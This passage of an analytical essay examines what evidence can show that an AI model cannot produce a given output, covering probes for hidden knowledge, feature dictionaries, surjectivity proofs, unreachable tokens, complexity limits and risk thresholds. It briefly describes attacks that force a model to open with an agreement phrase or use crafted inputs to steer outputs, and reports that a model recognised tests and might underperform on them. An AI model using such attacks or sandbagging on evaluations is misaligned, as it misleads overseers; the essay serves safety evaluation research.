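Probes are more useful for finding knowledge that a model does not express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much of this hidden knowledge three models had. They first needed a definition of knowledge that would apply to outputs and activations alike. For each question, they take a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and score every answer by some rule:

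Knowledge = share of (right, wrong) pairs in which the right answer scores higher

External knowledge is how well a rule can rank answers using only the model's token probabilities. Internal knowledge is how well a rule can rank them when it can also use the model's intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge if a rule with access to those computations ranks the answers better than every rule limited to token probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

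The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used a language model to grade them, and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. The internal rule was a linear probe trained on other questions. The three external rules were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

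The probe did better than all three external rules for every model and question type. On average, internal knowledge was 40% higher than the best external measure, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The table shows Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
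|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The generation probabilities rank three of these pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

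For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Under a stricter rule, which also required the right answer to have a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2% of all questions.

These cases are more convincing when the list of candidates is long, because a random ranking of N answers puts the right one first one time in N. The definition requires the probe to beat every external rule, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three, so a better way of questioning the model might close some of the gap. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled answers, but the right answers in its training pairs were ones that the model gave readily. If anything, this would have biased the probe against answers that the model never gives.

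### What hidden knowledge does to claims from sampling

After a run of 1,000 failures, the rule of three still gives 95% confidence that the model produces the answer on that prompt less than 0.3% of the time. But a tester who concluded that the model lacked the fact would have been wrong on about one in six of these questions, as measured by the probe.

Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so their samples provide little evidence about other prompts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompt. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model usually supplied it when given the source text preceding it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when questioned about them in several ways. With reasoning, models recalled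 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. Their test of whether a model encodes a fact may be too generous, because a long passage can make the answer easier to guess, although they tried to exclude guessable facts.

### Whether recognising an answer is producing it

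Calderon and colleagues also found that models had more trouble with reversed questions, which ask for the subject of a fact instead of its object. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, where the models could recognise answers they did not produce.

Recognition refutes a claim that the information is absent, provided that the ranking is reliably better than chance and the question does not give the answer away. Whether someone could also use it to produce the answer depends on the number of candidates. Someone with a model's weights could use a probe to score the name of every bus manufacturer and keep the highest-scoring one. For a question about a person's spouse, the candidates could in principle include everyone alive. There are too many possible pages of instructions to score them all, so a search would work only if the probe could also score unfinished texts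 and guide it word by word.

The model's own samples are a convenient list of candidate answers, but they often omit the right one. Gekhman and colleagues found that the three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to every list that lacked it raised it to 32.0%. The last 8.3 percentage points came from questions whose right answer the probe could pick out but the model had not produced in 1,000 tries.

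Hidden knowledge is therefore weaker evidence against a claim that no feasible search would get the model to produce something than against a claim that the knowledge is absent. A model may hold enough information to tell a correct procedure from a flawed one, even if no one can get it to write the correct procedure with any feasible effort. A developer relying on this distinction would have to argue that better prompts or fine-tuning would not get the model to write it.

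### Listing every feature

A probe can only test for something an evaluator has thought of. To support claims that a model will never do something, Olah proposes the more ambitious approach of finding all of its features, the separate concepts and properties that its activations represent. Evaluators might then be able to go through the whole list and check that nothing on it was dangerous. A program could work through a list of a billion features, although it could not work through 10^94 prompts.

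Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it would require solving both superposition and scalability. Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. According to this theory, models represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. Researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature, and they label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

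Feature maps may still miss most of a model's features because there are so many. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may have a billion or more.

Even a complete list of a model's features would not show everything the model can produce by combining them. In the last section's example, the list might contain "blue" and "cube" but have no entry for a blue cube, though the model can draw one. A pocket calculator can likewise multiply millions of pairs of numbers without storing any of the products. If a model works out a dangerous procedure from general chemistry, every feature involved might look harmless. Evaluators would then have to check how the features can combine, and there could be too many combinations to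 check, just as there are too many prompts.

The main objection to the proposal is that behaviour may not break down into a finite list of features with fixed meanings. Some of the evidence concerns how networks represent features. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Experiments have contradicted the strong hypothesis by showing, for example, that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A complete list is still possible, because it could include circles as well as directions, but a dictionary of directions alone may be incomplete however long it is.

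A defender of the proposal could reply that arbitrary facts, such as the random birthdays, must leave some specific trace in the weights. This is a good argument about facts, but the trace may not have its own entry on the list, and we can infer little about skills from it.

A feature with a dangerous-sounding label also does not necessarily mean that the model is dangerous. A model may need to represent a harmful request in order to refuse it, so a check that rejected every model with such features could reject safe ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the paper version of Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for deception, unsafe code and dangerous information, but the researchers "don't think the mere existence of these features" should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

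Some researchers doubt that feature dictionaries are the right way to list a model's parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that the evidence for superposition was misread and that people can now understand most neurons directly, even in very large models. If this is correct, a complete list of parts already exists, since anyone with the weights can count the neurons, but an evaluator would still have to find out what the neurons can do together.

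### What current methods miss

Current dictionaries are far from complete. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for an 18-layer language model by replacing one of the main kinds of component in its layers with learned features. The largest stand-in had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so this figure excludes many of the easiest cases. They also did not explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on.

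The table gives four other measures of what is missing. The Qwen figure comes from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* collects the rest.

| What researchers tried to explain | Model | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations, extrapolated to an unlimited number of features | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% |
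| Variation in activations outside the single largest direction | Qwen-2.5-7B | 33% |
| Influence on the output, traced through the network | The 18-layer model | 39% |
| Individual prompts, judged by whether the explanation was satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 75% |

The percentages measure different things, so comparing them does not show which model is better understood. They can also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. The dictionary for Qwen appeared to explain 99.96% of the variation, but about 99.9% of the variation lay along one direction, which the dictionary reproduced almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan found that the dictionary missed a third of the remaining variation.

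They also trained dictionaries repeatedly on the same data from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another. Treating the largest direction separately mostly fixed this for the top features, but across whole dictionaries only 44% to 68% of features had a match. If two equally good runs produce such different lists, an evaluator has little reason to think either is complete.

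A claim of absence depends on which features are missing. The chess model is a positive control, because probes show that it represents the board. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, linear probes scored 0.98 at identifying properties of the board, while single features from the best dictionaries scored 0.48. Relying on those features one at a time would have missed much of what the model represented.

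Artificial data allow a stricter test because researchers know the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 sparse autoencoders on such data. The autoencoders reproduced the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of true features. In another experiment that the survey describes, where some features were much more common than others, dictionaries explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Dangerous knowledge is presumably rare in training data, so a dictionary may be especially likely to miss it.

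Larger dictionaries may not fill these gaps. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that larger dictionaries mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. Even a small unexplained remainder may still matter. In an Anthropic experiment that the survey recounts, one component accounted for 6–7% of the variation in a model's representation of a concept. Swapping that component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the representation.

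### What inspection can support

The two best-known industry interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour. Lindsey bases this change more on urgent safety work than on any proof that a full explanation is impossible. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

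Inspecting a model's internals can already reveal abilities that its outputs don't show. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%. The researchers already knew that the model could answer the questions, so the result is a successful positive control rather than a discovery.

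Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. In safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes represented a conversation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported this reading. This matters for claims that a model cannot do something, because a model that recognises a test might underperform on it.

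Inspecting a model's internals can rarely show on its own that something is absent. At a minimum, a probe would have to detect the information in models known to have it, including models altered to hide it, and score no higher on the tested model than on a reference model retrained without the relevant data. A probe that easily reads a fact in an ordinary model but misses it after the unlearning method RMU is applied fails this standard. Inspection is more promising for networks small enough for researchers to understand completely, because they can then try to prove what the network will do.

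## What can be proved about a model's possible outputs

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to try, so in principle it could show, without any testing, that a model cannot produce a given output. But the most general theorem about what networks can output counts against such claims.

### Why every output has an input

Mathematicians call a network surjective if every output has an input that produces it, as in Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem from the first section. The proof for a single block of a network is short. Modern language models consist of a stack of blocks. Each block takes a vector x, normalises it, computes something from the result, and adds that to x:

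g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales x to a length below a fixed limit. The function f can be any continuous function. Because its inputs have limited length, its outputs do too, so the block moves a vector by at most some distance M.

In one dimension, suppose that the output differs from the input by at most M, that M is 3, and that the output we want is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. The output changes continuously as the input rises from 7 to 13, so it must equal 10 for some input in that range.

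With thousands of dimensions, the same idea needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. For a target output y, define

F(x) = y − f(LN(x))

The length of F(x) is at most the length of y plus M, so F maps a ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some point x* satisfies F(x*) = x*. Rearranging gives x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, so the block turns x* into y.

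A stack of such blocks can also reach every output, since we can work backwards from the last block to the first. The argument uses only one property of f, its continuity, so the theorem still holds after any amount of safety training. It also depends on the normalisation and on adding x back in. Without them, an attention layer or a simple two-layer network can leave whole regions of outputs unreachable.

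### Vectors are not prompts

The theorem's inputs are arbitrary vectors, but a chat user can enter only text. A language model has one fixed vector for each token, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens provides only 50,000 points in a continuous space. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different text prompts lead to different internal states, and they found no exception in billions of tests on six models. This is compatible with surjectivity over vectors. All possible prompts can be listed one by one, but the vectors fill a continuous space, so almost every vector corresponds to no prompt.

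Limits on a model's output vectors do not prove that any text is out of reach, because the model only has to rank the right token first at each step, and many different vectors do that. Jiang and Haghtalab also consider a network that outputs a vector and then receives that vector as its next input. Each block adds only a limited amount, so the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first, which makes some pairs of outputs impossible. But real language models turn each output into a token before reading it back, so this does not prove that any sentence is impossible either.

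The theorem therefore does not settle whether every output has a text prompt that produces it. But a model will usually copy out a text when told to, as the first section noted, and this mostly settles the question.

Jiang and Haghtalab tried their method on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after the model's training, and 25 strings of random words. For each target token, they adjusted one input vector in 200 small steps, until the network output the token at that position. This took about ten seconds per token on one graphics processor and worked for all 45 texts, including a 37-word *Times* sentence.

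The researchers supplied one tailor-made vector for every token GPT-2 produced, so the content of the sentences came from them and not from the model. They conclude that in copyright disputes, the output alone is poor evidence that the text was in the training data if someone had free control over the input.

The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is also surjective, so surjectivity doesn't imply ability. Someone looking for the right input has to know the output already. The theorem is therefore less worrying for outputs that are dangerous because of the information they contain, though an attacker may need to know only part of the output. Some attacks force a model to begin with a known phrase of agreement, and the model then continues with information the attacker did not have. Jiang and Haghtalab see a greater danger in robotics. They prove that, for one common design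 of robot controller, almost any sequence of movements can be caused by some sequence of observations. A person who wants a drone to hit something may already know the flight path and lack only a way to make the drone follow it.

Finding an input that produces a given output may still be infeasible. But Jiang and Haghtalab warn against relying much on this, because a problem can be intractable in its hardest cases and easy in the cases an attacker needs to solve.

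### Noise that no one would draw

The theorem applies more directly to image generators, because their input is already a continuous vector. In a deterministic diffusion model, each step from noise to image adds a limited change. By the same argument, every image has some starting noise that produces it, whatever the model's training. The result does not extend to samplers that add fresh noise along the way.

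However, the noise that leads to a given image may be extremely improbable. For a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the noise is a vector of 12,288 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its length is nearly always within 2% or 3% of 111. If an image requires noise 10% longer than that, the chance of drawing noise at least that long is below 10^-51. The noise would also have to point in the right direction.

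People who run an image generator on their own computers can choose the noise, and Jiang and Haghtalab cite earlier work in which researchers constructed noise vectors to produce harmful pictures. Users of a website that draws the noise for them cannot choose it. A claim that an image generator cannot produce something should therefore state whether the noise counts as an allowed input.

### Tokens that can never rank first

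Some proofs do exclude outputs. The simplest concerns the last step of a language model, in which each token t has its own row of weights, w_t. The model multiplies this row by the final activation vector h to get the token's logit:

z_t = w_t · h

If one token's row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits for every h. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the token's logit can at most equal the highest of their logits. Greedy decoding will therefore never choose the token after any prompt, except possibly in a tie.

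This can happen because models have many more tokens than dimensions. A translation model might have 30,000 tokens, each with a row of about 1,000 numbers, and some rows could end up surrounded by others. But this isn't inevitable. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that a low-dimensional output layer does not by itself restrict which token can rank first. For example, any number of points can lie on a circle without any of them being an average of the others.

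Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 public models. For each token, they ran a quick search for an activation vector that would make that token the most probable. If the search failed, they used a slower program to determine exactly whether such a vector existed. It existed for every token in the seven language models. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had tokens with no such vector, but these were mostly single characters and strings of odd symbols, and only two were word stems.

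Unreachable tokens are more common in compressed models. People often save memory by quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. In *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, Pappalardo (2026) found that rounding can make several tokens' rows identical, so none of them can rank first alone. The table shows how many more tokens became unreachable when one simple method rounded the weights to 8 bits.

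| Model | Newly unreachable tokens | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 264 | Reserved tokens (235) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 287 | Reserved tokens (254) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 834 | Thai (550) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 298 | Thai (196) |

Reserved tokens are special markers that ordinary text does not contain, so losing them rarely matters. The smaller Qwen model lost 550 of its 2,550 Thai tokens, but text containing the same letters can usually be spelled with other tokens. In Wikipedia articles, the letter strings of these lost tokens appeared about 466,000 times, and the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) used other tokens every time. Across 32 million positions of Wikipedia text, an unreachable token was never the correct next token for any of the three 8-bit models that Pappalardo checked.

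Pappalardo found that with coarser rounding, at 3 bits, GPT-2 could no longer choose 175 tokens, including single digits. In 400 documents, the original model chose the correct digit in 52 places where the compressed model could not. GPT-2's predictions were already very poor at 4 bits, so nobody would use the 3-bit version in practice.

The proof applies only to greedy decoding, since a plain sampler gives even these tokens a positive probability. It also applies only to the exact weights in use, and some compression formats leave the last layer at higher precision. The converse does not hold, because a token that ranks first for some activation vector may still be unreachable if no prompt produces that vector.

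### What a model cannot compute in one pass

Other proofs concern the problems that a model can solve. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it computes the next token in the same number of consecutive steps however long the prompt is.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the usual formal version, which Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers and that its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Under these conditions, circuits in a class called TC0 can compute the result of one pass. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

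Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and asks where each cup ends up. A person can easily answer by keeping track of the order, but the problem seems to require working through the shuffles one after another. Complexity theorists believe that TC0 circuits cannot solve it for sequences of every length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) builds on this problem to show that, if they are right, a one-pass transformer cannot reliably find the end of a chain of links. *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes a similar argument about determining whether a path connects two points in a network.

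A model can avoid this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the next input, so it can record the order of the cups after every shuffle and work out only one shuffle at a time. The table shows how the limit depends on the number of steps. It combines results from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and the August survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

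| Intermediate tokens for a prompt of length n | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Still only those in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Includes any that need only a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to any power of n | Includes any that a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n |
| Unlimited | Any that a computer can solve |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of reasoning steps lets a model solve problems it otherwise could not. A claim that a model cannot solve some kind of problem must therefore state a limit on how much the model may write before answering. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning, so limits on what a model can compute in a single pass do not apply to their final answers.

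These results describe what a model could do with the best possible weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes that training may not find those weights, so a model can fail at a task that is theoretically within its reach. The upper limits hold however the model is trained, but they rule out only being right in every case, not producing any particular output. For example, a one-pass model can answer "yes" or "no" to any question about whether a path connects two points, and some of its answers will be correct.

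The limits also concern what happens as prompts grow without end, and they may exclude nothing at practical lengths. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem by Chen and colleagues that needs no unproved assumption. Their task is a chain of lookups, in which each answer determines what to look up next, and the chain gets longer with the number of layers L. A transformer cannot do the task in one pass if

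H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens), d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number and n is the length of the prompt. With GPT-2's 12 heads of size 64 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 12,288. With one such layer, the theorem applies only if the prompt has at least 12,288^16 tokens, or about 10^65, and with two layers, about 10^1047. The theorem is correct and unconditional, but it does not show that any real model will fail on any prompt that someone could write.

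### When the assumption turns out to be false

The argument about shuffled cups rests on an unproved conjecture that TC0 circuits are weaker than those of a larger class, NC1. Many other limits in computer science also rest on unproved conjectures, and some lost that support in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Under the strong version, the number of steps the best possible algorithm needs gets close to 2^n as the conditions involve more variables.

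Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of about n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every positive constant c. The strong version is also false, because it implies the ordinary one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which a Claude model discovered. Both companies also wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

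Some of the results that lost their support concern attention, the operation that compares each token in a prompt with the others. Its computing time grows with the square of the prompt's length, so researchers have looked for faster versions. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that, if the strong hypothesis holds, no algorithm can accurately approximate attention in much less than quadratic time unless the numbers involved are small. A developer who relied on this result to argue that a model with faster attention must lack some ability would now need a different argument.

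The conclusion could still be true because, as Fortnow points out, the failure of the two hypotheses does not make their consequences false. The refutation also has no immediate practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

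Much of the evidence for such hypotheses was a long run of failed searches. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like the strong hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier on why people believed two similar conjectures about the speed of algorithms. The draft's first reason is that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which it calls "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. The searches that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis used AI models, so the earlier failures partly reflected who had been searching.

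A proof that depends on an unproved assumption is still useful, but a claim based on it should name the assumption. This holds even if a computer has checked the proof, because the check confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

### Certificates and compact proofs

Another approach is to prove something about one network on a limited set of inputs. If the set is small enough, a tester can run every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and running them all with greedy decoding is feasible for a small model. Adding a third token raises the number of prompts to 125 trillion.

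For larger sets, a verification program can run a range of values through the network. Given a picture and a limit on how much each pixel may change, it calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take, layer by layer. If the final ranges leave only one possible label, this proves that none of the infinitely many permitted changes to the picture can alter the classifier's answer.

The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose that an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both compute x, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. But a program that tracks only ranges uses the range 0 to 1 for each unit and calculates a range of −1 to 1 for the output, so it cannot exclude an impossible output such as 0.5. In a network with many layers, the excess width accumulates until the ranges exclude almost nothing. More careful methods track how the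 units depend on one another, but they take much more computation.

A certificate can also cover variations of a text. If a prompt has ten words and a user may keep each word or replace it with one of five listed synonyms, the certificate has to cover about 60 million prompts. It doesn't cover a completely different prompt, and people searching for dangerous outputs usually succeed by finding a different approach. These certificates are therefore better suited to systems with restricted inputs than to chatbots.

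Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. There are 16.8 million lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, so a program can prove a network's accuracy by trying them all. A compact proof reasons about large groups of lists together. For instance, if the network gives more attention to larger numbers, a bound on the difference in attention can cover all the lists whose largest number exceeds the others by a certain margin.

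The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the small leftover parts of the calculation that had no apparent pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for each part, and these add up, as the ranges do in a certificate.

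These proofs set a minimum accuracy but don't rule out any particular output. A proof that a network is right on at least 95% of the 16.8 million lists still allows any output on up to 840,000 of them. Proving that a model cannot produce something would require a bound that holds for every input. This is harder for large language models, which have far more possible inputs and far more unexplained computation.

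### Limits on what one training item can add

A developer can also prove something about the training procedure instead of the finished network. A training procedure has differential privacy if adding or removing one item of data can change the probability of any result only slightly. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item, and for any event S,

P(S after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(S after training on D′) + δ

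The event could be that the trained model writes out a certain passage when given a certain prompt. Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0, and a model trained without the passage would write it with probability 10^-12. Training on the passage once can then raise this to at most 2.7 × 10^-12. These probabilities are averages over the randomness in both training and sampling.

The training program achieves this by limiting how far any one item can change the weights at each step, then adding random noise to the change. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model.

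Because the bound applies to any event, it also covers whatever people do to the model afterwards, provided they do not get the item from somewhere else. They can search over prompts, fine-tune the model or read its activations, and training on the item still makes success at most 2.7 times as likely. No other evidence discussed so far covers all of these methods at once. The comparison must be with the same method applied to a model that never saw the item, since a search over a million prompts would also make that model more likely to produce it.

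The main weakness is repetition. If the passage occurs in 20 items, the bound applies 20 times and the factor becomes e^20, or about 5 × 10^8. The probability could then rise from 10^-12 to about 1 in 2,000. Differential privacy therefore limits memorisation much better for a letter that appears once than for a widely quoted novel. It also provides no protection if other data make the passage predictable, because the probability without the item would already be high.

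Most practical methods have a δ above zero, which matters a great deal for rare outputs. If δ is 10^-10, the upper limit for a single copy is about 10^-10, a hundred times the original probability. With 20 copies, δ alone adds about 3 percentage points to the limit.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a related standard for copyrighted works. They compare the model with one that had no access to the work, and require that no output be more than a fixed factor more likely. One way to achieve this is to split the training data into two parts, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each part. The combined model then gives each output y a probability of

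P(y) = min(A(y), B(y)) / Z

where A and B are the two models' probabilities and Z is whatever makes the total equal 1. Suppose that only the first model has seen a poem, and that it recites the poem half the time while the second does so with a probability of 10^-12. If Z is 0.5, the combined model recites it with a probability of only 2 × 10^-12.

This fails if copies of the poem are in both parts of the data. It also weakens when a program combines the models one token at a time, which is far easier than comparing whole texts. A Z of 0.9 at each token allows a factor of 1.11 per token, which grows to nearly 40,000 over 100 tokens.

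### Why "harmful" resists proof

Proving that a model will not produce something requires an exact definition of it. Such a definition is easy to write for a token or a passage. A program that deletes every reply containing a given sentence provably prevents the system from showing that sentence, however the network behaves. Jiang and Haghtalab take their theorem as further evidence that safety training needs support from some kind of filter. But a filter for an exact sentence lets through the same sentence with one word changed, and a definition that covers every paraphrase is much harder to write.

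A developer might instead define "harmful" as whatever a classifier scores above 0.5. A verification program could then, in principle, prove that no input in a given set makes the model produce text that scores above 0.5. But the classifier is another network that makes mistakes, and the proof would not rule out harmful texts that it misses. Lowering the threshold would reduce the misses but also count more harmless answers as harmful.

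Harm also depends on facts outside the text. The same program can be a security test or a break-in, depending on whether the computer's owner agreed. Whether instructions are dangerous depends on whether they work, which may take an experiment to find out. Several answers can each be harmless and become harmful only when someone puts them together, so a definition applied to one output at a time would miss them. A model could also write something harmful in a code that the reader understands but the definition does not cover.

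Even in pure mathematics, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Szeider did this for OpenAI's Lean proof and found that its statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. In that case, experts already agreed on what the Exponential Time Hypothesis was. People agree far less on what counts as harmful. A developer can still prove that a model avoids some precise stand-in for harm, but has to use testing and judgement to assess whether the stand-in captures the harm.

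## How much evidence the stakes demand

Apart from a few narrow proofs, every kind of evidence so far leaves some chance that the model has the ability. Anyone who relies on the claim that a model cannot produce something has to decide how small that chance must be, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

### The decision rule

Someone who accepts a false claim treats a dangerous model as harmless. Someone who rejects a true one holds back or restricts a model for nothing. Let P be the probability, given all the evidence, that the claim is false. Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when

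P × cost of wrongly accepting < (1 − P) × cost of wrongly rejecting

Dividing both sides by 1 − P turns the probability into odds. The rule is then to accept the claim when the odds that it is false, multiplied by the loss from wrongly accepting it, are less than the loss from wrongly rejecting it.

The odds after a test are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the rule also determines how strong the test result has to be. If L is the cost of wrongly accepting the claim divided by the cost of wrongly rejecting it, then, as Kaur shows, the result must satisfy

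Likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts at even odds that the model has the ability, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower to justify release. Starting from a 10% chance, a ratio of 0.09 is enough, while starting from 80% requires 0.0025. Two people who agree about the test results can therefore disagree about whether to release the model because they started with different probabilities.

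The table shows how many independent trials, all without the output, are needed to meet the threshold of 0.01. The middle column gives Kaur's figures, which again use half the success rate as the rival hypothesis. The last column uses a rival rate of zero.

| Success rate if the model has the ability | Clean trials needed against half that rate | Clean trials needed against zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 |
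| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

Rarity increases the number of trials needed much more than high stakes do. A success rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. Raising the cost ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, because each trial without a success lowers the odds that the model can produce the output by the same factor.

More trials help only up to a point, because the likelihood ratio cannot fall below the share of capable models that would never show the ability on the test's prompts. To reach 0.01, a test has to detect the ability in at least 99% of the models that have it, and only positive controls can establish that. If a tester starts out considering every detection rate equally plausible, and the test then detects the ability in all n controls, the probability that it would miss the next capable model is 1/(n + 2). With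 11 controls, that is about 0.077. Reaching 0.01 takes 98 controls that resemble the model in question, and the test has to detect the ability in all of them.

Trials with human participants have a similar limit. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend a 95% detection rate. If a study with that rate and a 5% chance of a false alarm finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Starting from even odds, this result justifies accepting the claim only if a wrong acceptance is at most 19 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If it were 100 times as harmful, the study would need a detection rate just above 99%.

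### Where the costs come from

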